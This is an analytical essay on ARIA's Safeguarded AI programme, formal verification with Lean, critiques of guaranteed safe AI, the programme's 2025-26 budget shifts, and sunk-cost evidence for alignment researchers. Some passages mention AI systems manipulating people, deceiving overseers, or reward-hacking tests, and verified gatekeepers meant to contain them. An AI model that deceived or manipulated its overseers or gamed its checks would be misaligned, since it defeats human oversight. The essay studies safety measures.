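A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, which ARIA named as an example in its call, does the final check in a small core called the kernel. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, explains that as long as the kernel is sound, errors in the rest of the software can't let a false proof through. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, so most users start from existing mathematics.

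AI models have made formalisation much faster. Freer (2026), in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, reported formalising a classic result of probability theory in a little under three months, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. The theorem concerns random sequences whose probabilities do not depend on the order of the terms. His project has about 43,500 lines of Lean and 667 theorems and lemmas. He worked from a textbook with three complete proofs, and the definitions of the objects involved had been settled for decades.

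Nobody seems to have published a Lean version of logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Logical induction looks easier to formalise, since its definitions have hardly changed since 2016 and its proofs are written out in full. For infra-Bayesianism, someone would first have to choose between the signed measures of 2020 and Gelb's contributions, or formalise both and prove how they relate. A Lean version of either would help learners. Lean would reject mistaken proofs, which addresses the worry of one reader of the 2022 exercises that beginners might wrongly believe they had proved something. A newcomer could also ask an AI model to fill in a skipped step and use Lean to confirm that the result was correct.

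A verified proof may still establish the wrong property. In the ward with the stronger coupling, a multiple of 8 completes the stability proof. But if the power supply is steady, the ward is at its target and the heater starts 10 degrees too hot, the ward warms by more than 7 degrees before cooling. The proof is correct, since stability means only that the temperature returns to its target. An auditor who wanted the patients never to overheat would have needed to ask for a limit on the peak temperature, and Lean cannot detect that omission.

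Research on new frameworks often gets stuck at this stage. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, written during the SERI MATS fellowship, describes an attempt to complete a logic that Kosoy had outlined. Some of the maps the logic needed were not continuous, so the paper tries several categories that might give it a meaning, but none of them works. The difficulty was finding a definition, which a theorem prover needs before it can prove anything. AI could still have helped by testing each candidate quickly and showing which required property failed. That would make wrong definitions quicker to discard, which might matter more to a new framework than faster proofs.

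ARIA's own mathematics is also a problem for proof assistants. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs proposed a new type theory, the kind of formal system Lean is built on, because existing languages did not support some structures that category theorists use. Their project is one of the seven that ARIA has closed.

### Can anyone build the world models?

The main published criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that any proof will be about a simplified model and not about the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with one, a prover would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance lander. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely on Mars, or that a faulty transistor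 would not stop the computer. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks it is no substitute for making general-purpose AI safe.

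Ammann replied in early 2025 that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. A safety proof that covers every outcome the model allows will then also hold in the real world, and rough bounds on the starting conditions are often enough for this. She said the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do.

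One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this type could be both feasible and non-vacuous, and added that a monitor would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The remark about monitors is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. The worry about vacuity is serious. If the ward's designers can promise that the power disturbance stays within 0.1, the proof shows that the temperature stays within about 0.12 degrees of its target, but if they can promise only that the disturbance stays within 10, the bound is 11.5 degrees, which is true but useless. Whether a sound model is also useful has to be settled separately for each field.

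Ammann's examples don't fully settle the question. She describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, where three extra springs were enough to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most human players, but she acknowledges that nobody has a certified limit on the simulation's error. It is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound. For biology, she suggests testing each protein of a virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and blocking any virus that might get in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. It still requires a reliable way to predict whether two proteins interact, and Hatfield-Dodds's doubts apply to that sort of prediction.

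Another reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, given that the approach is aimed at AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology. The post's partial answer is to have the verifier accept only a solution that it can prove to be both correct and unique. The AI system can then either give that one answer or decline, which leaves it very little room to manipulate anybody. The reader had anticipated this and wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work would still be possible under such a restriction.

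Progress in AI since then has strengthened Ammann's case on proofs more than her case on models. She wrote in May 2026 that this progress had been faster than the programme first assumed, but Dickson had already granted that proofs would get easier. Both sides are most optimistic about software, where the thing to be modelled is itself a formal object, and ARIA has made cybersecurity its initial focus for applications. Ammann cites as a precedent a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. In that programme, verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

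## What did ARIA drop in 2025 and 2026, and what did it keep?

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI (TA2) in late 2025. A few months later it dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids (TA3) and turned to cybersecurity. It kept the tools strand (TA1), which includes the new mathematics, and gave it the £18 million once meant for machine learning. ARIA's main explanation is that AI models had improved faster than it expected. Better models make tools for checking their work more valuable, but it is less clear that they do the same for the new mathematics.

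### The end of the machine-learning strand

TA2 was supposed to train AI systems that could use the TA1 tools. In an early call for interested organisations, ARIA asked for models that could check whether a plan was safe and for agents trained to keep safety guarantees over a limited period. The team would have had to work in a secure environment to keep model weights and most specific algorithmic ideas from leaking. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single organisation an £18 million grant for the whole agenda. The call that opened TA1 (ARIA, 2024) was worth about a fifth as much.

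In Phase 1, ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 and report against technical milestones that it would propose and ARIA would help refine.

ARIA selected no team. The programme's director, David Dalrymple (known as "davidad"), explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, supported this. He now expected AI companies to develop, without ARIA's help, many of the abilities TA2 was meant to create. Just before applications closed, he thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

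He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the decision in a call.

The £18 million was never at much risk, since Dalrymple could have finished the competition and rejected everyone. Stopping early saved reviewing time and freed the money sooner. Still, his remark shows that he was prepared to continue a process he had designed while expecting nothing from it, and that a colleague with less invested in it saw the alternative. This looks more like inertia than a sunk-cost error, because ARIA had spent little on Phase 2. Dalrymple may also have felt some obligation to the applicants. Any team that had spent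 its Phase 1 funding on a proposal now had no grant to apply for, which the interview doesn't cover.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

The first TA3 projects dealt with physical and operational problems. For example, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA had planned a second funding round, but announced early in 2026 that it would not take place.

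The reason was how companies release AI. Most developers reach a powerful model through a general-purpose interface that accepts almost any request. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate guaranteed safe AI as a safer kind of access, with a "gatekeeper" that checks the proofs. This would reduce the risk from dangerous models only if people could not easily get the same abilities elsewhere. ARIA said that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." That hypothesis was about the AI market, so its failure had no bearing on whether the mathematics worked.

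A gatekeeper also needs governments and companies to insist on it. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA says international agreement on such a system has become less likely to come in time, and the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. A verified defence works without any agreement. If a water company installs a firewall with a proof that it blocks certain attacks, the company is safer whether or not anyone restricts access to AI.

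A firewall of this kind was Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. He thought AI would soon bring big changes, so the programme needed results sooner, and software gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. He also cited the American military programme that had tested verified software on a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who had led it, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Her appointment may have made cybersecurity a more natural choice, though Dalrymple cited the programme only as a precedent.

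ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes the resulting call as worth £20 million, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. The teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software and prove its main properties, and a separate red team attacks the result. By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. That averages £2.75 million per project, about 17 times the highest possible average for theory projects funded from ARIA's first-year budget.

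The call remains open. One batch closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals but had not set the next date, and it warned that it might make no awards in some rounds. (ARIA now calls its applications strand TA2, the old name of the cancelled one, so its newer pages are easy to misread.)

### The new thesis and the new director

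Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in the spring of 2026, after almost three years, and became a technical adviser. *Term-limited by design* (ARIA, 2026) presents the change as normal, since ARIA's directors usually serve three years and can extend by two. It also argues that a fixed term forces directors to cut projects that aren't working. When ARIA announced the handover, it said that the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

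Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so it was harder for her than for a new director from outside to write off her predecessor's projects without admitting a mistake of her own. But she had also been in the conversation that ended TA2, and the new thesis is hers.

Under that thesis, ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's £59 million, to TA1 to widen TA1's aims and speed up its work. As evidence of progress in AI, Ammann cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. By May, ARIA had allocated all the money for TA1, and the remaining money was for applications.

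Ammann does not say how much of the £18 million went to theory and how much to software and the other parts of TA1. Even if ARIA doubled the £1.9 million it had planned for the second phase of theory work, the extra £1.9 million would be only about a tenth of the £18 million. Most of the money probably went to building tools, so it is much better evidence of ARIA's confidence in verification tools than in category theory.

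### What Dalrymple came to believe

Dalrymple (davidad) changed his mind about the risk from AI as well as the budget. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals, he said he now thought AI development was likely to end well. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. The dialogue seems to date from early 2026, while he was still director.

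In *Dialogue*, his conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he described how his beliefs had changed. Until 2012 he thought that a mind superior to ours in every way would also be morally superior. From 2016, systems such as AlphaZero, which mastered board games without learning anything about human values, persuaded him that a system could be highly capable without being moral. By 2025 he still thought this was possible in principle, but he also thought that the most efficient way to build a capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good. This, he said, made alignment "much much easier than I had thought."

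The original case for guaranteed safe AI assumed that nobody could trust a powerful system's intentions. Dalrymple now said that people could trust AI agents to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and that proofs would catch the mistakes along with any remaining deception. He wanted tools that Claude Opus 4.5, a model already in use, could work with immediately, and said he was taking the ARIA programme in that direction. He had also lost most hope for international governance, which he had strongly supported in 2023. He blamed weaker political interest, the progress of openly available models and China's growing ability to make its own chips.

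Dalrymple kept the tools while his reasons for wanting them changed. Attachment could explain this, but so could the tools' usefulness under both sets of beliefs, since a proof checker rejects a bad proof whether its author was careless or dishonest. Ammann's thesis also relies less on optimism about AI than Dalrymple does. She wants a method that works without blind trust in AI agents, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

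Outside comment has concentrated on Dalrymple's optimism and said little about the budget. Alfour objected that long conversations with language models reshape a person's judgement, because the models are not a reliable source of truth. Dalrymple said his confidence had returned because of talking to models, and admitted that he would have avoided them if he had cared only about his own epistemic integrity. Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, thought that either the models had fooled one of the people who best understood the risks, or technical alignment was basically solved. He later conceded that his summary of Dalrymple's position was unfair. There are also other possibilities, since Dalrymple could be right about the direction of progress and still be overconfident.

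*Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post written when the first thesis appeared in early 2024, praised the plan as the most credible alternative to scaled-up transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Its writer considered transformers too flawed to be a credible path to safety. Two years later, the programme was designing its tools for transformers, a direction the writer would probably have liked less.

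### Commitment or usefulness

| Part of the programme | Position before the decision | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, tools and mathematics | Teams under contract | Kept the contracts, funding and objectives; added £18 million to the strand |
| TA2, machine learning | Phase 2 grant not yet awarded | Cancelled it |
| TA3, first round | Teams under contract | Let them finish; considered extending a few |
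| TA3, second round | Call planned | Replaced it with cybersecurity |

ARIA dropped only work it had not yet awarded and kept all the work already under contract. The clearest case is the first round of TA3, which continued even though ARIA no longer believed one of the assumptions behind it. This supports the view that ARIA kept the mathematics because it had already committed money and people to it.

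However, keeping a contract is not necessarily a sunk-cost error. Suppose ARIA has spent £800,000 on a £1 million project whose result now looks worth only £400,000. Nobody would start the project today, but finishing it makes sense because the remaining £200,000 would produce a result worth £400,000. Breaking the contract would also make universities warier of working with ARIA, which is a switching cost.

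No contract tied the £18 million to TA1, so contracts can't explain why ARIA spent it there. Adding money to an old project is the classic sign of the sunk-cost fallacy, but it is also sensible when the project's prospects improve, and ARIA makes a good argument that they had. If AI companies make finding proofs a hundred times cheaper, a team that ARIA pays to train its own proof-finding model loses most of its value, while a language for stating precisely what a system should do becomes more valuable because people can prove much more. ARIA already expected in its 2024 call that AI systems would eventually use the languages, so it did not invent this argument to justify the change.

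Another reason Dalrymple gave was that AI companies need hard new tasks to train their models on, and an open-source toolkit could supply them. A proof has to cover every case, so a model can't earn its reward by passing a few tests with a trick. The models would then get better at using the toolkit, which would make it more valuable. Releasing the toolkit openly is a considerable change from TA2, which would have kept most of its ideas secret, and it could also help companies build more capable systems.

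These arguments support verification tools in general, and the new mathematics is only one kind. ARIA wanted a common language for mixed systems such as power grids, but a firewall is software, which existing proof tools handle well. The turn to cybersecurity therefore moved the programme's first demonstrations to the area that needs the new mathematics least. Ammann intends to extend the work to hardware and then to physical systems. She also calls the TA1 work a set of long-horizon bets, which is somewhat at odds with Dalrymple's view that the programme had to make a difference sooner.

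If AI models will soon have the abilities that TA2 was meant to develop, they may also soon be able to design modelling languages, which is a further difficulty for ARIA's reasoning. ARIA could answer that a shared standard is valuable because many people adopt it, however easy it is to write, but that would be a reason to finish quickly and recruit users rather than fund more theory. On the evidence so far, usefulness explains the decision about the tools strand better than past commitment does, though either explanation fits the mathematics considered alone.

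### A test the mathematics could fail

The theory teams could define the modelling languages well and on time even if nobody outside the programme used them. The cancelled TA2 team would have had technical milestones to meet, and the cybersecurity teams have attackers trying to break their software. The closest check on the theory teams' work is ARIA's planned survey of the teams, which is confidential.

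Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as applications that demonstrate verification on important systems and a TA1 toolkit "that makes those demonstrations possible." This is close to a test of the new mathematics, but she also describes the applications teams as applying current capability. If all eight cybersecurity projects succeed with existing proof tools, ARIA will have its demonstrations but will have learned almost nothing about the new mathematics.

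A direct comparison would be more informative. ARIA could give two groups the same AI models and the same task, such as proving that a battery charger with several operating modes never overheats its battery. One group would use the TA1 languages and the other would use Lean with its existing libraries. ARIA would choose the measure in advance, perhaps the cost of a finished proof, and say how large an advantage would justify more theory. The task should involve a physical system, because the new mathematics ought to have an advantage there. If it did worse than Lean there and ARIA kept funding it for the same purpose, past commitment would be the more likely explanation.

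ARIA's own records could also show what other uses it considered for the £18 million, and whether the money went to new teams or to those it already supported. They could show whether any of the seven theory projects that had closed by August 2026 ended early because of poor results, since a project may close because its term is over.

The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain the open-source toolkit after that. Other organisations will have to decide whether to pay for it or use it. If a grid operator or an AI company has no past investment in the TA1 languages to protect, its choice will be better evidence of their value than ARIA's.

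## Does the cost of learning a framework make people slower to leave it?

Researchers who change subject usually produce less for a while, so someone who has learned a difficult framework often has a good reason to stay in it. The years already spent may also hold people back, but this is less certain. Past spending clearly affects people's answers when psychologists ask about imaginary investments, but the results are inconsistent when real money or effort is at stake.

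### Staying or switching

Suppose a researcher produces 3 units of useful work a year in her current framework. In another subject she could produce 4, but only after a year of retraining in which she produced nothing. If her results will be useful for five more years, staying gives 15 units and switching gives 16. With four years left the totals are equal, and with three years left staying gives 9 and switching gives 8.

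The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. If a researcher produces *s* units of work a year by staying and *w* a year after switching, and retraining takes *r* years, then switching produces more work overall when the time left is longer than *rw*/(*w* − *s*) years.

| Years left | Stay | Switch, one year of retraining | Switch, two years of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
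| 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 | 32 |

The years she has already spent matter to this calculation only because they affect its numbers. She produces 3 units a year because of what she has learned, while a beginner in the same framework might produce 1. If much of what she learned is general mathematics, retraining may take only six months, and switching would then produce more in total if she has more than two years left.

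The sunk-cost fallacy would lead a researcher to wrongly count the years she has already spent on a framework as a reason to stay. Suppose she has spent six years on it and counts abandoning them as a loss of 2 units. If retraining takes a year, she would leave only if she had more than six years left, when four should be enough. The bias wouldn't change the decision of someone with two years left, who should stay anyway, or someone with ten, who would leave despite it. So a moderate sunk-cost effect could exist and still change only close decisions.

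### When the results arrive only at the end

The calculation changes if the framework produces nothing useful until it is finished. Suppose it needs five more years of work and will then be worth 20 units. If the researcher has five years left, staying produces 20 units and switching produces 16. If only four years are left, staying produces nothing and switching produces 12. A shorter horizon therefore favours leaving, whereas with steady output it favoured staying, because there was less time to make up for the output lost to retraining. MIRI's leaders gave a similar reason when they stopped supporting agent foundations, and it would have been just as good a reason after one year as after eleven.

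Finishing is rarely certain. If her chance of finishing in time is *p*, staying is worth 20*p* units, so with five years left she should stay only if *p* is above 80%. If the finished theory would be worth 400 units instead of 20, she should stay if *p* is above 4%. Two careful people can therefore make opposite decisions about the same framework because they disagree about its potential value, which nobody can measure in advance.

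The case for finishing gets stronger as the work proceeds, as it does for a contract that ARIA has mostly paid for. After three of the five years, she needs only two more to earn the 20 units, while two years in the other subject would earn her only 4.

### Experiments with tickets, planes and ski trips

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) charged the first 60 buyers of a university theatre's season tickets $15, $13 or $8, at random, for the same ten plays. They excluded six people who were buying as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 for those with a $2 discount and 3.29 for those with a $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

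The design is sound, and a lottery for course fees would use essentially the same one. But the evidence is weak, since the differences are statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one, which is odd if attendance depends on how much people have spent.

Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with a questionnaire. Students imagined running an airline that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor began selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. When other students considered spending $1 million to start building such a plane, only 10 of 60 said they would.

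Part of this gap may be sensible, because $1 million completes a $10 million plane in one case and pays for only $1 million of development in the other. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and repeated the second question with $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But those students had to pay ten times as much to get the plane. To isolate the sunk cost, the study would have needed a group that could get a $10 million plane for $1 million without having already spent anything. A researcher with a half-finished theory is in a similar position to the airline, because the work already done leaves less to do.

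Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that the trips fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. In a later version, the students had supposedly won a free choice between the trips from a radio station, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took this as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake, and drew no firm conclusion. The result also casts doubt on the original one, because people who have paid nothing can't be trying to justify what they paid. They may have assumed that the more expensive trip was better.

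When Arkes and Blumer changed the airline question to be about a company called Acme instead of the student's own, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. This suggests that people find it somewhat easier to stop someone else's project. Arkes and Blumer also asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 41 among students whose company had nearly finished the plane and 34 among those considering a new project. If investment raises people's estimates in this way, asking researchers how promising their framework is will not reveal the bias, because their answers will already include it.

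### Later reviews and replications

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 comparisons from research between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with high sunk costs favoured the option they had already invested in by 0.50 standard deviations more than people with low or no sunk costs (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). With an effect of this size, the average person with high sunk costs would favour that option more strongly than about 69% of people with low or no sunk costs. Results varied between comparisons far more than chance would explain.

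Roth and colleagues distinguish between using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and deciding whether to put more into an unfinished project. A researcher beginning a seventh year on a framework faces the second kind of decision. The average sunk-cost effect was 0.44 for unfinished projects and 0.58 for tickets and similar purchases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a longer gap between paying and choosing went with a weaker effect for purchases and a stronger one for unfinished projects.

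Young people and students showed larger effects, so the average may overstate the effect in experienced researchers. Familiarity with economics made no reliable difference. Arkes and Blumer found the same when they gave the ski question to students who had just studied sunk costs, so knowing the concept may not protect alignment researchers.

This evidence is mostly about money. Roth and colleagues left out studies of invested time or effort unless the studies gave an hourly rate to convert it into money. They also warn that the results for unfinished projects may include other influences, such as a wish to complete whatever is nearly done, however much it has cost so far.

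Results are less consistent when people face real consequences. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia in which households bought a water purification solution at different prices. There was no sign that those who paid more used it more. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to keep digging there.

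In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (2022), Negrini, Riedl and Wibral had people invest in a project and then decide whether to invest more to continue it. They did not find the standard sunk cost bias. In an earlier version, *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020), they wrote that hypothetical scenarios strongly suggest a bias but that the few studies with real incentives are inconclusive.

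Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, also call the effect "empirically elusive". In their model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Random discounts, the method used in the theatre study, may then fail to produce the effect, possibly because a discount feels like a gain instead of a smaller loss. If so, a lottery for discounts on the fee of an infra-Bayesianism course would have the same weakness, and finding no effect would be only weak evidence against it.

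Researchers invest mainly effort in a framework, and the evidence on effort is mixed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people earn a lottery by working at a task, then let them exchange it for a clearly better one. 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of the effect was explained by people's tendency to value things more once they own them, whether or not they worked for them. But Bogdanov et al. (2026) report that an earlier finding about sunk mental effort failed a series of direct replications.

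People may also feel bound by what others have invested, as a new director might on taking over a predecessor's programme. Olivola (2018) examined this in eight experiments that asked 6,076 people what they would do in hypothetical scenarios, using samples several times larger than those of earlier studies. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint, describes two pre-registered experiments designed to observe what people actually do. According to its title, they provide evidence for the effect.

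### When past spending is a good reason

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to sunk costs is rational in many situations, because past spending can carry information, people have reputations to protect, and money and time are limited. Economists often teach that rational people ignore sunk costs.

The information can count for or against continuing. Suppose a conjecture has a 50% chance of being provable, and if it is provable, each year of work has a 20% chance of producing the proof. The chance of success in the first year is 10%. After six years without a proof, the chance that the conjecture is provable has fallen to about 21%, and the chance of success in the seventh year is about 4%, less than half what it was in the first.

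Now suppose a provable conjecture always takes exactly three years to prove. Two years without a proof are then no evidence against it, and she still has a 50% chance of proving it in the third. If she doesn't, she should stop. People who disagree about whether to continue with infra-Bayesianism may simply disagree about which of these examples it resembles more. Those who see its definitions as groundwork for later theorems would expect several years with few results.

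Reputation matters most to people who rely on others' trust. A mentor who persuades students to learn a framework and drops it a year later will find it harder to recruit the next group. ARIA would run a similar risk with universities if it broke its contracts. Neither would face this loss of trust if the project had never begun.

Limited funding can also make it sensible to continue a project that nobody would start today. A researcher two years into a three-year grant may know of a better project but be unable to switch, because the new project would take two years and only one year of funding remains. The Safeguarded AI programme has a similar constraint because it ends in late 2027, which would leave little time to finish a new theory project.

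In all three arguments, past effort matters only because it affects what will happen next or what a person should expect to happen. Someone who follows the usual rule of ignoring sunk costs could therefore accept all three, as long as they estimate the future costs and chances correctly.

The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged the rule that people should ignore sunk costs, and Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replied that his criticisms fail. One possible argument against the rule is that counting sunk costs may help people who give up too easily. A researcher who loses motivation in the third year of every project may finish more of them if she feels bound by the work she has already done. But the same habit would harm someone who tends to stay too long, and an outsider usually can't tell which kind of researcher someone is.

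*Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost bias partly makes up for imperfect memory. A person may forget exactly why she thought a project was worth starting, but if she remembers putting a lot into it, she can infer that her reasons were strong. This makes most sense for a long project whose founders wrote little down. It is less convincing for infra-Bayesianism, whose founders published their motivation in detail.

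These explanations can't easily account for some experiments. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants the exact probability that a project would succeed. These participants still showed the effect, although they could learn nothing more about the odds from past spending. The people who kept the worse lottery also had nothing to learn from the work they had put in. So some people probably do make a mistake. But a researcher deciding whether to leave a framework does not know its odds of success, and her reputation and grant are at stake. Her situation is much closer to those that McAfee and colleagues describe.

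### What it costs to change field

The best evidence on the cost of changing field comes from American medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder in this area. Each call was for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and had a budget of about $2 million to $3 million. Myers measured how similar each of 453 calls was to scientists' published work and looked at who applied.

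Scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but had far less effect.

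Myers used these choices to estimate how much money would persuade a scientist to change direction. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article for general readers, Myers (2019) put the figure at roughly $4 million for a 30% change, a common size of change in his data. That is much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. In the abstract of his earlier working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which he considered qualitatively small, would take four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

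He also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. Most winners probably drifted back to their earlier subjects once the money ran out, or the losers caught up in some other way.

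The $4 million measures scientists' reluctance to change topic, so it may include more than valid costs. Scientists who switch have to learn new methods and may need new equipment and staff, which are switching costs. They may also enjoy their old subject or value their standing in it. Some may hate to waste years of work, which would be a sunk-cost effect. Myers's method combines these, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the reluctance is a mistake.

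Ryan Hill and colleagues measured results instead in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025). They calculated how far each of millions of papers and patents was from its creators' earlier work, and found that impact fell steeply as that distance grew. This penalty is a switching cost, since it falls on future work. A researcher who expects it and stays is making the same kind of calculation as in the table. If changing subject permanently cut her output in the new subject from 4 units a year to 3, she would never make up for the year of retraining, and she would produce more by staying however many years she had left.

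Evidence of a fallacy would have to show that people stay even when they could expect to do more valuable work by moving, after allowing for the penalty. An average penalty can't show this, because the people who moved were not a random group. Some may have moved because their old subject was failing, and their new work might have done poorly anywhere. People who expected the largest penalties probably didn't move, so the average may also understate the penalty they would have faced.

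Paying people to switch may be worthwhile even when switching is expensive. Myers found that more productive scientists apply to the NIH's targeted calls, which may more than offset the extra cost of those calls. He also knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. For someone leaving a custom framework, such a grant could pay a salary during the year of retraining. They would lose just as much work, but the funder would bear the financial risk.

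### What changes in a very small community

Nobody seems to have directly studied sunk costs among alignment researchers, or what they lose by changing subject. The best available evidence comes from students and medical scientists, and it applies only partly to people who use their own mathematical frameworks.

The dollar figures are the least useful, because a medical scientist who changes topic may need a differently equipped laboratory, while a mathematician mainly needs time. Publications would also be a misleading measure of how far a researcher has moved. Kosoy's thesis on bandits looks like ordinary learning theory, so someone who moved from infra-Bayesianism to bandits might seem to have moved very little, even though much of her knowledge of the framework would no longer be useful. Someone who moved between two frameworks in agent foundations might also seem to have stayed in the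 same field, even though she would have to learn the new one almost from scratch.

Impact is also harder to compare. Hill and colleagues could measure it because most papers and patents have many potential readers. A theorem about infradistributions has very few, and several of them collaborate with its author. If she moved to a larger field, more people might use her work even if its quality fell. Her measured penalty could then be zero or even negative, although she still lost a year to retraining.

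In a community this small, a departure also affects the people who remain, because the same few people write the papers, check the proofs and teach newcomers. In the example with five years left, switching gains the researcher 1 unit. If her colleagues lose a total of 0.2 units a year by taking over her teaching and reviewing, that cancels her gain. A researcher who stays for this reason is responding to a future loss, though one that falls on other people. That loss depends on the framework being worth continuing. If it isn't, her departure might help her colleagues by making them reconsider their own plans.

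Reputation also gives a specialist in a custom framework a stronger motive to stay than a medical scientist has. Someone who drops one topic in a large field can still be known for others, but most of the specialist's reputation is among the few people who understand her framework, whom she would disappoint by leaving. She can have this motive without committing the sunk cost fallacy. The same motive may make her less willing to say that the framework is failing.

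The experiments avoid this difficulty by telling participants that the project has gone badly. In the airline question, everyone knows that a competitor has a better plane, but in a small research community someone has to recognise the failure first. The Acme version of the question suggests that asking someone with no stake in the project would help, but anyone who learns infra-Bayesianism well enough to judge it, as Matolcsi did, has already invested months in it.

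The effect is also difficult to detect because so few people work on these frameworks. A study would need about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding an effect as large as the average in Roth and colleagues' review, but only about three people work full-time on infra-Bayesianism and its parent agenda. A researcher could instead recruit from the whole technical alignment field, which has more than 600 people, and compare those who had changed subject with those who had not. But the results would be more about the field in general than about custom frameworks.
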